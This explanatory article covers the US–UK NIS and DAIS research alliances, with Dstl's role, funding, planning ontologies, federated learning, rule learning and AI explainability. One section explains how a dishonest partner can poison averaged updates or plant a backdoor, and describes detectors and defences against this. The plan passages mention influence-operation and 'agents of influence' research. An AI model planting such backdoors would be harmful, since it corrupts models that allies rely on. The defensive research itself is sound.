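# Dstl and the US–UK International Technology Alliances in network science and distributed analytics

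## How Britain and the United States set up and ran the two alliances

An International Technology Alliance (ITA) is a research partnership in which the British and American governments jointly pay one consortium of companies and universities to do basic research and publish the results. Two ran back to back, each with a consortium led by IBM. The International Technology Alliance in Network and Information Sciences (the NIS alliance, 2006–2016) studied the wireless and sensor networks that troops use in the field, and the people who plan and fight with them. The International Technology Alliance in Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences (the DAIS alliance, 2016–2021) studied how allies could share data analysis and artificial intelligence over such networks. The American government partner was the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL), and the British one was the Ministry of Defence.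 The ministry's research laboratory, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), supplied scientists to both alliances.

### The coalition problem

A coalition here is a group of armed forces from several nations that operate together, often at short notice and while only partly willing to share information. Preece and Sieck (2007) wrote in *The International Technology Alliance in Network and Information Sciences* that the vast majority of American and British operations in the previous twenty years had been coalition operations.

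*Distributed Analytics and Information Science*, a paper by Pham, Cirincione and colleagues that ARL and Dstl scientists presented in July 2015, contrasts such coalitions with NATO, which has permanent infrastructure and a settled membership. A coalition may gain or lose members during a mission, and each member brings its own networks, procedures and security rules. Dinesh Verma, who managed the NIS programme for IBM, gave two examples of the resulting difficulties in *International Team Tackles Key Communications Issues*, an article from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. A mission leader has to set security rules that satisfy both governments without hampering the mission, and soldiers trust data from their own countrymen more than foreign data.

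Conditions are worst at the edge, where small devices in the field work far from data centres and on slow or broken connections. Pham and colleagues list bandwidth, energy, computing power, storage and the soldier's own capacity to take in information among the scarce resources there. Most users are generalists with no training in data science, and their devices cannot depend on a central server or a central security service. Distributed analytics is proposed as a way round these limits. It splits the analysis of data across many devices and owners instead of doing it in one place. Its purpose is situational understanding, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (2020) describes a coalition version in which any partner may own any of the sensors or programs. A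 British soldier might have to decide quickly whether to trust an American unit's image classifier, and trust of this kind became one of the DAIS alliance's main subjects.

### The NIS alliance, 2006–2016

The NIS alliance ran from 12 May 2006 to 31 May 2016, according to the University of Southampton's *International Technology Alliance in Network and Information Sciences*. The governments had planned for five years, after which they would decide whether to fund five more, and in 2011 they went ahead with the second phase.

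IBM had won the work in a competition. Its press release that September, preserved as Imperial College London's *International Technology Alliance formed to drive joint research for U.S. Army* (2006), lists companies including Boeing, Honeywell, BBN Technologies, LogicaCMG and Roke Manor Research, and fifteen universities, including Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, Cambridge and Imperial College. Including the two governments, there were 25 partners, or 26 if IBM's American and British arms are counted separately. The release values the programme at up to $135.8 million over a possible ten years. Nextgov's *IBM to lead U.S., U.K. military technology consortium* gives $138.5 million, probably the same figure with two digits swapped. The trade publication Battle Updates expected the basic research to cost about $150 million, split equally between the two governments. All three figures are forecasts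 from the start of the programme, not records of what the governments spent.

Verma told AFCEA that ARL paid IBM in the United States, which contracted with the American members, and that the Ministry of Defence paid IBM in Britain, which contracted with the British members. Funding was therefore separate, but research teams included people from both countries. Three people guided each of the four research areas, one from the British government, one from ARL and one from the consortium. The areas were network theory, security across systems with different owners, the processing and delivery of sensor information, and coalition planning and decision making. The first twelve projects ranged from the carrying capacity of sensor networks to the cultural differences between British and American planners.

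According to Verma, the governments started the alliance because they thought they lacked a proper science of coalition operations on modern networks. David Watson of IBM UK called the programme "deliberately about fundamental science". Separate British and American contracts covered transition, which means moving a research result into a funded development programme or into military use. Both alliances worked at the bottom of the scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs), which defence planners use to measure how mature a technology is. The scale runs from 1, where someone has observed a basic principle, to 9, where a system has been proven in operation.

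### Controlled English and the planning experiment

One example of the alliances' research is the Collaborative Planning Model, which researchers from IBM, Honeywell, Boeing, ARL and Dstl developed to record the reasoning behind military plans. A headquarters traditionally sends its subordinates a finished plan on paper. It gives each unit its orders but mostly leaves out the reasons for them, so an officer who finds an order odd or impossible cannot see which assumption to question. The model is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations that software can process. It covers tasks, objectives, resources, times and places, as well as the assumptions and reasoning steps that led to each part of the plan.

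The language that went with it, Controlled English, is a simplified English with a fixed grammar and an agreed vocabulary, which a person can read and a program can parse. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015) lists it among the world's controlled languages and credits the alliance with defining it. In one plan, a task to find the enemy includes lines such as "has the unit 'Recce Troop' as executor" and "has 100 as minimum duration". Ordinary prose is quicker to write, but software cannot infer from it that a delay to one task will push back the next.

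In *Hybrid Rationale and Controlled Natural Language for Shared Understanding*, Mott, Braines and colleagues (2010) show the intended benefit with an invented case that they reviewed with a military planner. A battle group must destroy an enemy force by hour 11. The troops will take two hours to cross a river and then three hours to fight, so they must cross between hours 6 and 8, and they need artillery cover during the crossing. The artillery officer replies that no guns are available because one unit is too weak, another is busy and the third is out of range.

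The battle group's planner challenges the last point, and the officer explains the reasoning. At hour 4, the third unit still has 30 kilometres to travel. On the long desert route it can average 10 kilometres an hour and would arrive an hour late. On the short route it can average 20 and would arrive half an hour early, but another battle group is using that road, and doctrine forbids both to move on it at once. Now that the commander can see that doctrine is the obstacle, he or she gets a waiver, the guns take the short route and the plan works.

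The researchers evaluated the model three times with military planners. *Lessons Learned from an Evaluation of a Shared Representation* (Dorneich, Mott and colleagues, 2012) describes the last evaluation, a joint exercise in which officers in Britain and the United States planned a brigade operation. A British colonel, a British major and an American major filled four roles, with the American planning first the artillery support and then one battalion's manoeuvre. The officers worked with paper, pencil and maps while experimenters entered the plans into three programs that IBM, Boeing and Honeywell had built independently. The experimenters kept the officers away from the software so that its immaturity would not affect the test of the underlying model.

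The colonel's plan went to the majors, and the experimenters merged the majors' plans back into it. The exercise also revealed differences that a common vocabulary does not remove. The two armies used some of the same words to mean different things. The American wanted more detail than the British planner expected, including the depth of the river at the crossing, and the two sides disagreed about who should supply which information about artillery targets.

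So the model could carry a plan between different programs and between two armies. The evidence for the larger claim, that recorded reasons help planners understand one another, is anecdotal. Only three officers took part, no comparison group planned without the model, and nobody rated the plans, because plan quality was outside the study's aims. One researcher found the brigade plan easier to grasp and remember once he knew the reasons for it, and the researchers felt that two of the officers used the recorded links between tasks as "tools for thought". Mott and colleagues likewise call their observations of planners informal. The experimenters also added concepts to the model during the exercise, so the exercise was a better test of whether the model could be extended than of whether it was complete.

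This work was part of the NIS programme. Dorneich and colleagues cite funding from agreement W911NF-06-3-0001, whereas the DAIS alliance ran under W911NF-16-3-0001. Controlled English remained in use after the NIS programme ended. The DAIS paper *Human-Agent Reasoning about Civil-Military Consideration Using Controlled Natural Language* applies it to coalition planning around food shortages in a host nation.

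### The DAIS alliance, 2016–2021

The governments opened the competition for a successor while the NIS alliance was still running. A notice of 11 December 2014, reproduced in SAM Daily's *US Army Research Laboratory and UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)* (2014), invited offers. The Army Research Laboratory's *Distributed Analytics and Information Science (DAIS) ITA* gives 31 August 2015 as the deadline for proposals. An IBM-led consortium won again, and its first research period started on 21 September 2016, according to the *Initial Program Plan (IPP) Summary of Accomplishments*, which the alliance published under the name DAIS ITA.

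The new consortium was smaller. Brady (2016), in *Army lab announces new alliance with UK Ministry of Defence*, lists ten universities: the University of California at Los Angeles, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Pennsylvania State, Purdue, Stanford and Yale in the United States, and Cardiff, Imperial College London, Southampton and University College London in Britain. Half of them had belonged to the NIS alliance. The companies were IBM, Raytheon BBN Technologies, Airbus and BAE Systems.

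The government scientists who framed the research questions later helped lead the research. Cirincione, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on the coming programme, became the American manager of the alliance. DAIS ITA's *Biennial Program Plan, 2018* (2018) lists his four co-authors, two from ARL and two from Dstl, as government leaders of its two technical areas. Each area also had one leader from industry and one from a university. The first area, Dynamic, Secure Coalition Information Infrastructures, dealt with networks, security and computing services that rearrange themselves as a mission changes. The second, Coalition Distributed Analytics and Situational Understanding, dealt with analysis, the soldiers who use it and the groups those soldiers are trying to understand.

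The 2018 plan describes the end goal as a "distributed brain". Each nation's devices would form a sub-brain, and the sub-brains would work together somewhat as the two hemispheres of a human brain do. Behind the metaphor is a fairly definite engineering demand: a pool of sensors, handsets, drones and vehicles should go on analysing data when it loses contact with headquarters, and should draw on the larger computers there whenever a connection returns. DAIS ITA's *Biennial Program Plan, 2020* (2020) breaks this into four problems:

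- Autonomicity: how devices can manage themselves unattended, for instance by learning their own rules of behaviour.
- Federated decision making: how devices can learn separately while disconnected, then share knowledge and decide together when a link is up.
- Robustness: how the system can protect itself against bad or malicious data, including data and models from partners.
- Human–machine federation: how to combine what people know with what machines learn from data.

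The 2018 plan set out a ten-year agenda, with five years to understand how such a brain might work and five more to build a physical system. The DAIS alliance ended in September 2021, after the first five years and before a physical system was due.

The alliance's published plans do not give its cost, and neither does ARL's page on the competition. The 2018 and 2020 plans both list a budget chapter in their contents, but the published text of each ends before that chapter.

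Like the NIS alliance, DAIS ITA had one component for basic research, with results in the public domain, and two for transition, one American-led and one British-led. DAIS ITA's 2020 plan places transition outside the scope of the basic research but provides for a team, with nine Dstl staff among its collaborators, to help researchers run experiments, consult military advisers and build final demonstrations that might interest the transition side. The plan allows those demonstrations to use simulation or extrapolation to show work not yet implemented, so work that appeared in them did not necessarily exist as working software.

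One strand of the research studied people. Under DAIS ITA's 2018 plan, researchers modelled how groups form, split and turn hostile, and searched social networks for "motifs", small recurring patterns of ties among a few people. They proposed to test their methods on records of terrorist networks, bullying on Twitter, friendships among American teenagers and alliances between states. The plan lists peacekeeping and the study of terrorist cells as military uses, and includes a method for finding "agents of influence", the members of a partly hidden network who matter most to its connections and flow of information. DAIS ITA's 2020 plan added a scenario on social influence operations, with Dstl as one of the partners, and a game in which AI agents and people would play together against human or machine opponents. The achievements listed in the alliance's final report include studies of how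 negative attitudes spread and of influence maximisation, the problem of choosing whom in a network to persuade so that an opinion spreads furthest. Some of this research concerned the coalition's own cohesion, while some concerned people outside it and aimed, according to the final report, to understand "the potential of interventions to influence behaviour".

### Output and review

DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021) gives the alliance's size as about 70 academic and research staff and about 36 PhD students. Its publications table shows 494 external items: 390 conference papers, 98 journal papers and 6 patents. The report's overview gives an earlier count of 461, but the alliance's legacy website gives 494.

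According to the final report, 81% of the output came from people at more than one institution, 60% was international and 36% had government authors. These percentages cover all 838 items the alliance recorded, including 344 internal ones, which were mostly papers for its own conferences, along with posters, demonstrations and technical reports. In its first sixteen months, DAIS ITA counted 94 articles in peer-reviewed journals and conferences. Authors from several organisations wrote 90% of these, and 32% had a government co-author, so government scientists did contribute meaningfully to the published research, at least early on.

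The alliance relied on selective journals and conferences, and on an annual peer review by a panel of British and American experts, to judge the quality of its work. The panel called it "a challenging, well integrated, and well-managed program". The reviewers were most impressed that its leaders had kept academics working on military and coalition problems while keeping the research basic enough for selective conferences and prestigious journals, a combination they thought extremely rare among funded programmes. The alliance commissioned this review and published the verdict, in a passage that praises its management and science, contains no criticism, and does not address whether any of the results would work in the field. In June 2021 the alliance received a team award from the US–UK Science and Technology Stocktake, which DAIS ITA cites as a testament to the scientific collaboration.

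## Sharing models, rules and knowledge between allies

Allies who will not pool their data, and whose network links often fail, can still share what they have learned from that data. DAIS researchers worked on ways for devices to exchange model parameters, rules of behaviour, and definitions of the events a commander wants to hear about. Most of this research dates from 2018 to 2021, and they tested it mainly in laboratories and simulations, on public datasets.

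### Training one model on several allies' data

In federated learning, several owners of data train one model together by exchanging its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without sharing their data. A server sends every device the same starting parameters. Each device makes one or more small adjustments to reduce the model's error on its own data, then returns the adjusted parameters. The server averages them, giving more weight to devices with more examples, and sends the average back for the next round.

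Suppose a British device has 600 examples and calculates a value of 2.0 for one parameter, while an American device has 400 examples and calculates 3.0. The new joint value is (600 × 2.0 + 400 × 3.0) / 1,000 = 2.4. The server combines every other parameter the same way and never receives the examples.

Devices can train locally without the network, but they need it to average their models. Wang, Tuor and colleagues (2018) worked out how many local steps a device should take between averages with a fixed budget of time, energy or bandwidth, in *Adaptive Federated Learning in Resource Constrained Edge Computing Systems*. Earlier federated learning used a fixed number of steps. Suppose, for example, that a local step takes 1 second, an average takes 10, and the budget is 220 seconds. Devices complete 20 local steps if they average after every step, and 110 if they average after every ten.

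The extra steps have a cost, because each device drifts towards a model that suits its own data. If devices average after every step, the result is mathematically the same as training on the pooled data. With more steps in between, Wang and colleagues proved that the gap between the averaged parameters and those that central training would have reached from the same starting point is at most

h(τ) = (δ/β) [(1 + ηβ)^τ − 1] − ηδτ

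Here τ is the number of local steps between averages and η is the size of each step. The gradient is the direction and steepness of the model's error, which training follows downhill. β limits how fast the gradient can change, and δ measures how far the gradients on individual devices differ from the gradient for all the data together. The gap is zero after one step. Its limit is η²βδ after two steps, slightly more than three times that after three, and more than 45 times η²βδ after ten. If all the devices hold identical data, δ is zero and they can take any number of local steps without creating a gap.

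The alliance's algorithm balances this drift against the budget. Each time the server averages the parameters, the devices report how long their steps took and how their errors and gradients are changing. The server uses this to estimate the quantities in the formula, chooses the number of local steps expected to give the lowest final error, and sends that number out with the new parameters. With an unlimited budget, it would choose one step. The proof assumes that the error function is convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum. This is not true of neural networks, so the evidence for them is experimental.

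Wang and colleagues built a prototype from three Raspberry Pi computers and two laptops, which communicated over Wi-Fi in an office building. They usually allowed 15 seconds for training and averaged most results over 15 runs. On the prototype they trained three simple kinds of model, using handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), records of appliances' energy use, and records of how people used a web environment. The Raspberry Pis were too weak to train a fourth kind, an image-recognition network, so they trained it in simulation on MNIST, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They also varied how they divided the data among the devices, from a random split to one in which each device received only one or a few kinds of example.

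The best fixed number of steps differed from case to case, and the adaptive method came close to the best result in all of them. In simulations with 5 to 500 devices, it matched or outperformed a fixed ten steps. It sometimes beat central training, but the central training ran on a single Raspberry Pi holding all the data, which is much less powerful than a data centre.

In one comparison, Wang and colleagues let fast devices send updates without waiting for slow ones. When the devices held different kinds of data, training became unstable and less accurate because the model became biased towards the data on the faster devices. They therefore kept the version in which the server waits for every device. In a coalition, an ally whose radio has failed could hold up such a system, and testing on a working office network shows more about how it handles limited time than how it handles broken links.

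Another of the alliance's methods, one-shot federation, does not require partners to be online together. Each partner sends a description of how its data are distributed, and a server generates artificial examples from the descriptions and trains a model on them. DAIS ITA rates the method at TRL 3 and describes the resulting model as equivalent to a centrally trained one, but gives no figures.

Models have since become too large for many small devices. *AdaptSFL* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2024) splits the model so that the device trains one part and a server does most of the computation. The method adjusts where it splits the model and how often it averages the devices' parts. Kin Leung, a co-author, also worked on the 2018 method.

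### Detecting a dishonest partner

Averaging lets every participant influence the joint model. In the example above, the American device could raise the joint value from 2.4 to 5.0 by sending 9.5 instead of 3.0, since (600 × 2.0 + 400 × 9.5) / 1,000 = 5.0. A careful attacker would make a less obvious change. DAIS researchers showed that a participant could plant a backdoor, which makes the joint model misclassify chosen inputs while the attack stays hidden. One of their defences limits the damage any participant can do by keeping only the largest changes in an update and capping their size.

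Researchers at IBM in the United States and the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) instead trained a detector to run on the server and pick out malicious updates. According to DAIS ITA's *Summary of Accomplishments* (2021), it reached an AUC of 99.8% and also performed well on kinds of attack that were not in its training data. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen malicious update a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 50%.

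That is different from catching 99.8% of attackers. Whoever runs the server must still choose a score above which it rejects an update, and they cannot work out from the AUC how many honest allies' updates it would then reject. DAIS ITA's summary also leaves out the dataset, the attacks and the number of attackers, so readers cannot judge from it how hard the test was. The detector also has to examine each partner's update, which a partner may not want. The researchers were starting to look at cryptographic methods that would hide individual updates from the server.

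*FedNIA* (2025) describes a way for the server to detect dishonest participants without needing their data. The server feeds random noise into each participant's model and compares the internal responses with those of the joint model. The server may also be dishonest. In an active gradient inversion attack, it tampers with the joint model so that the updates it gets back reveal the participants' training data, even though that data never leaves them directly. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.9741 for detecting such attacks in one set of ten simulated runs.

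### Devices that learn their own rules

A jointly trained model may recognise a vehicle, but a device also needs policies, which are rules for what it may or should do. A central service normally issues these. The alliance wanted devices to learn policies from past decisions and to write new ones when cut off from that service, with the policies in a form people could read and check.

Its main tool was FastLAS, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The user supplies background knowledge, a description of the kinds of rule allowed, and the examples (D'Asaro, 2026, *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*).

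In an invented example, a drone has observed an officer's decisions on three requests for its video. The officer approved two that came over encrypted links and refused one that came over an open link. All three came from units in the drone's own sector. FastLAS could learn the rule "share video if the link is encrypted", but the examples fit "share video if the link is encrypted and the unit is in this sector" equally well.

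Most rule learners favour the shorter rule, which here is also the more permissive one. DAIS ITA's *Summary of Accomplishments* (2020) notes that this can be dangerous if a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, while a stricter rule can be dangerous when a unit needs something urgently. FastLAS lets the user set a scoring function that determines which kind of rule it learns.

Earlier exact systems, which guarantee the best-scoring set of rules, began by listing every rule allowed. FastLAS uses the examples to build a much smaller list that is certain to contain at least one best solution, as *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) explains. DAIS ITA reports that FastLAS is 100 to 1,000 times faster than other exact systems. The first version achieved this on a restricted set of problems. It could not learn rules that refer to themselves or concepts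 that the examples did not show directly. A second algorithm, FastNonOPL, removed many of the restrictions, including the need for direct examples.

The alliance combined learned rules with a grammar to generate policies. An ordinary grammar defines which sentences a language allows. In an answer set grammar, the sentences are policies, and logical conditions attached to the grammar exclude those that do not suit the circumstances. The drone's grammar might allow "share video with allies" and "share positions with allies", with the learned condition that video needs an encrypted link. The drone would generate only the second policy until it had an encrypted link, then generate both without asking headquarters.

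The researchers tried the grammars on decisions by self-driving vehicles and on the resupply of coalition forces. According to DAIS ITA's final report, the system learns from few examples and is more accurate than existing machine learning systems. The programme's 2020 summary gives a narrower result for the vehicle test, where the grammars beat simpler machine learning methods on complex tasks when many examples were available. The final report places the work at TRL 4, validated in the laboratory and ready for a test in a real environment.

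FastLAS learns from logical facts, but a drone's camera supplies pixels. In *NSL*, Cunnington, Russo and colleagues (2020) therefore used a neural network to turn images into facts for FastLAS. Combining neural networks with explicit logical rules in this way is called neuro-symbolic AI. In their main test, the network identified handwritten digits on 4×4 Sudoku boards, and FastLAS had to learn what makes a board invalid, such as a repeated digit in the same row. Each board was weighted by the network's confidence in its least certain digit. FastLAS looked for short rules that explained as much of the total weight as possible, so boards with a doubtful digit had less influence on the rules it learned.

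The researchers then rotated the digits by 90 degrees on a growing share of the boards, which causes errors in a network trained on upright digits. When they trained on these boards and tested on correct, unrotated ones, NSL beat a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) at every level of rotation. With half the training boards rotated, the other two methods fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. When the test boards had the same share of rotated images as the training boards, NSL stayed ahead until that share reached about 40%. In a simpler test, sorting animals into classes, the random forest was sometimes slightly better, though its rules were longer and harder to read.

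These results support the claim that NSL can learn sound rules from faulty perceptions. They are weaker evidence for DAIS ITA's further claim that this makes an adversary's attack less likely to work, because an adversary would look for a more damaging change than a 90-degree rotation.

NSL learned from 320 boards about as well as the neural network did from 4,000, a 12.5-fold reduction in training data, though it had the advantage of being told how a Sudoku board is laid out. DAIS ITA's final report cites this paper but gives the reduction as three to four orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 10,000 times. The larger figure may come from another experiment, but the report does not identify one.

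NSL used a neural network that was already trained and kept it fixed. *NeuralFastLAS* (2023) describes a successor that trains the network and learns the rules together. FastLAS itself is still in use. *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) uses it and the related system ILASP to explain neural networks. D'Asaro's tutorial covers FastLAS 2.2.0, which has separate algorithms for directly and indirectly observed concepts.

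### Recognising patterns of events

Sometimes a person already knows the rule, and there is no time to collect examples. A single microphone can pick up an explosion or a siren, but a commander may care more about a complex event, which is a pattern of several such events across time and place. *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) shows a user defining a roadside bomb attack as a complex event. The user drags "explosion" and "siren" onto a screen, marks which sounds begin and end the event, and adds limits on time and distance. The software turns the drawing into ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, and the user can share the definition with allies.

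DeepProbCEP combines such a rule with a neural network. The network estimates the probability of each sound from the audio, and the logic program uses these estimates to calculate the probability of the whole pattern. If the network assigns a probability of 90% to an explosion and 80% to a siren, and the two estimates are independent, the probability of a pattern that requires both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

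The same arrangement makes training easier, because someone only has to mark when the complex event happened, not label every individual sound. The program compares its answer with that mark and passes the error back through the rule to correct the network. A purely neural system would have to learn the pattern as well as the sounds, which takes many more labelled examples. Neuroplex, developed at UCLA, reaches a similar result by training a second neural network to imitate the rule program. Changing the rule then means retraining that network, whereas a DeepProbCEP user can edit the rule directly.

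According to DAIS ITA, these techniques trained the best-performing model three to four times faster than pure deep learning, with up to 100 times less labelled data. The final report cites papers on both systems but does not identify the dataset that produced the figures. *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing* (2020) reports that DeepProbCEP needed far fewer labels than a purely neural system on data built from Urban Sounds 8K, a public collection of short city recordings. Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues found in *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021) that DeepProbCEP could also learn when a moderate share of the labels were wrong.

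The alliance's demonstrations on its situational understanding platform came somewhat closer to field conditions, using real video and audio from live exercises. One version added event rules that FastLAS had learned. The demonstrations showed that the parts worked together. In 2020 it was still unclear whether soldiers could write good rules under pressure, and Braines and colleagues were planning experiments with online volunteers and intelligence analysts.

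*An Empirical Evaluation of Neural and Neuro-symbolic Approaches* (2024) found that neuro-symbolic methods greatly outperformed purely neural ones on motion and audio data, but noted that the early systems DeepProbCEP and Neuroplex handle only simple timelines and patterns. Some researchers have since turned to foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. ARL helped fund one such study, *Toward Foundation Models for Online Complex Event Detection in CPS-IoT* (2025).

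### Finding and connecting services

Before allies' devices can combine their models and rules, they have to find one another. To do this, the alliance used vector symbolic architectures, which describe every sensor, program or task as a string of typically 1,000 to 10,000 bits. Mathematical operations combine several strings into one of the same length, so a single string can describe a whole chain of tasks. A device sends the string to its neighbours, and those whose descriptions match can join in, without a central directory. The researchers used strings to represent Shakespeare plays at several levels, from the whole play down to single words. Dstl took part in a later demonstration of service discovery for NATO. DAIS ITA estimates that special hardware could cut the energy these operations need by a factor of about 100.

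Software defined coalitions give each partner's part of the underlying network a programmable controller that can share links, servers and storage with the others. DAIS ITA rates most of this work at TRL 2 to 3. The prototypes include methods for predicting when the network will break apart and for recovering faster once it reconnects.

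## Explanation and uncertainty as guides to when to trust an AI system

An ally's classifier is useful to a soldier only if the soldier can tell when to trust it. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the system itself should supply the information needed to decide. Gavin Pearson of Dstl and Lance Kaplan of ARL were among the paper's eight authors. Trust calibration is the process by which users match their trust in a system to its trustworthiness. Poor calibration leads them to accept the system's errors or reject its correct answers.

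### The argument for showing both

People normally learn a machine's weaknesses by using it. After some weeks, an analyst knows which images a classifier tends to get wrong and checks those more carefully. In a coalition, the analyst may never use a classifier long enough to learn this, because it may belong to another country and the available services change with the analyst's location, the state of the network and the priority of other tasks.

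The systems will often face inputs unlike their training data. Partners train them on past operations, and nobody in the field has time to label much new data. Conditions change during the operation, and the enemy may tamper with what the sensors record. A system's past accuracy therefore does not guarantee that it will be accurate on new inputs. Since any single decision may have grave consequences, a good average record is not enough, and the analyst has to judge each output as it arrives.

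Tomsett and colleagues conclude from this that the system must show both what it has learned and the gaps in what it has learned. Explanations of its outputs show what it has learned, and estimates of its epistemic uncertainty show the gaps. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the thing observed, so more data does not remove it. For example, a classifier's uncertainty should be aleatoric if a photograph shows only the parts that two familiar vehicles have in common, and epistemic if the photograph shows a type of vehicle missing from the training data.

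The paper illustrates the argument with an analyst who watches for enemy vehicles through a remote camera and a classifier. The classifier identifies a vehicle, and the explanation shows that it relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so suspects a mistake. An uncertainty estimate alone might have falsely reassured the analyst, because the classifier had seen the pattern before. Later a vehicle appears in a new pattern, and the classifier reports high epistemic uncertainty. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst in this case, because the classifier has no sound basis for interpreting such an image and its explanation may be meaningless.

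The paper is a Perspective, a journal's format for argued opinion, and reports no experiment. Its authors call the example "somewhat contrived and overly simplified". An analyst who didn't already know about enemy paint would also learn little from the explanation in the example. Whether the proposal works depends on how accurate the explanations and uncertainty estimates are, and on what people do with them.

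### Who needs an explanation, and whether it is accurate

An explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to a commander. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) therefore distinguishes six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system. One of its scenarios is an operation to kill or capture a target the system helps identify.

| Role | In the military scenario | What this person wants |
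| --- | --- | --- |
| Creator | Staff of the partners' armed forces and their contractors | To improve the system |
| Operator | Military analysts | To give the system suitable inputs and pass on useful results |
| Executor | The mission commander | To make a good decision |
| Decision-subject | The target, or whoever the system identifies as the target | To understand, challenge or escape the decision |
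| Data-subject | Other people of interest and their associates, whose data trained the system | To know and control how others use the data |
| Examiner | Members of a later tribunal | To establish how the system and its users behaved |

One person may have several roles, which can conflict. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes in general as too coarse and too static. An auditor, for example, may want the same detail as a developer without having the developer's expertise. Explanations can also leak information to an adversary, who may use them to avoid detection.

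Saliency maps, a common kind of explanation for image classifiers, show which parts of an input mattered most to a model's output. In the camouflage example, the map would highlight the paint. Different methods produce different maps of the same image, and nobody has a correct map to compare them with, so researchers score a map by altering pixels and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. Confidence should fall quickly if they start with the pixels the map ranks highest, and slowly if they start with the lowest.

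In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues examined whether such scores are reliable. They trained one neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that the alliance also used for federated learning, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. They then applied four saliency methods to all 10,000 test images, along with an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network. They scored the maps by altering pixels in both orders, and with a third measure, faithfulness, which compares each pixel's rank with the effect of altering that pixel alone.

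They mainly tested whether a score ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector. The lowest was 0.04.

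The scores were also inconsistent with one another. The edge detector did poorly when the researchers altered the highest-ranked pixels first, but was among the best methods when they started with the lowest. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which method ranked first. A developer who relied on one score could therefore choose a method whose results depend little on how the network works.

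These results come from one network and one dataset, and the researchers present them as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. The results also concern the scores more than the maps. Earlier checks tested the maps directly, and some maps hardly changed when the underlying model did. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of those findings may be artefacts of the tasks used. Some maps may therefore be accurate, but an analyst has no dependable way to tell which.

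In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked online workers which explanations they preferred. For images, audio and sensor data, the workers preferred to see similar examples from the training data, and for the sentiment of a text they preferred highlighted words. These findings are useful to someone designing a screen, but people may prefer an explanation that does not help them spot errors.

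### Measuring what a network does not know

An ordinary classifier divides all its confidence among the classes it knows, even when the image belongs to none of them. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) demonstrated this in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* by rotating a handwritten 1. A standard network classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130, with high confidence in both ranges. Their method, which ARL and the Ministry of Defence funded through the DAIS alliance, gave increasing uncertainty beyond about 50 degrees.

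In evidential deep learning, the network produces an amount of evidence for each class, which may be zero but never negative. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. With K classes and evidence e for a class, the Dirichlet parameter for that class is e + 1. The parameters add up to S, and the uncertainty is K/S. The estimated probability of a class is its own parameter divided by S. For three classes:

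| Evidence | S | Uncertainty, K/S | Estimated probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 33.3% each |
| (9, 0, 0) | 12 | 0.25 | 83.3%, 8.3%, 8.3% |
| (9, 9, 0) | 21 | 0.14 | 47.6%, 47.6%, 4.8% |

In the last row the network has the most evidence and the lowest uncertainty score, yet the first two classes are tied. K/S is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is low here. The tie reflects aleatoric uncertainty, because the image resembles two classes that the network has learned well. The probabilities alone do not always distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Evidence of (90, 90, 90) gives each class 33.3%, just as no evidence does, but its uncertainty score is only 0.01.

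Such estimates can be used in logical reasoning through subjective logic. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) explains that subjective logic extends probabilistic logic to cases where the probabilities are themselves uncertain. A rule that combines an explosion with a siren could then return both a probability of attack and a measure of how much evidence supports it.

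The network learns to assign evidence by minimising a loss, a number that measures how bad its answer is. For each training image, the main part of the loss is

Σ [(y − p)² + p(1 − p)/(S + 1)]

The sum runs over the classes, where p is the estimated probability of a class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the first class is correct, evidence of (9, 0, 0) gives a loss of 0.06, no evidence gives 0.83, and evidence of (0, 9, 0) gives 1.56. If a network cannot classify an image, its loss is therefore lower with no evidence than with strong evidence for the wrong class. A further penalty, which grows over the first ten rounds of training, discourages evidence for incorrect classes.

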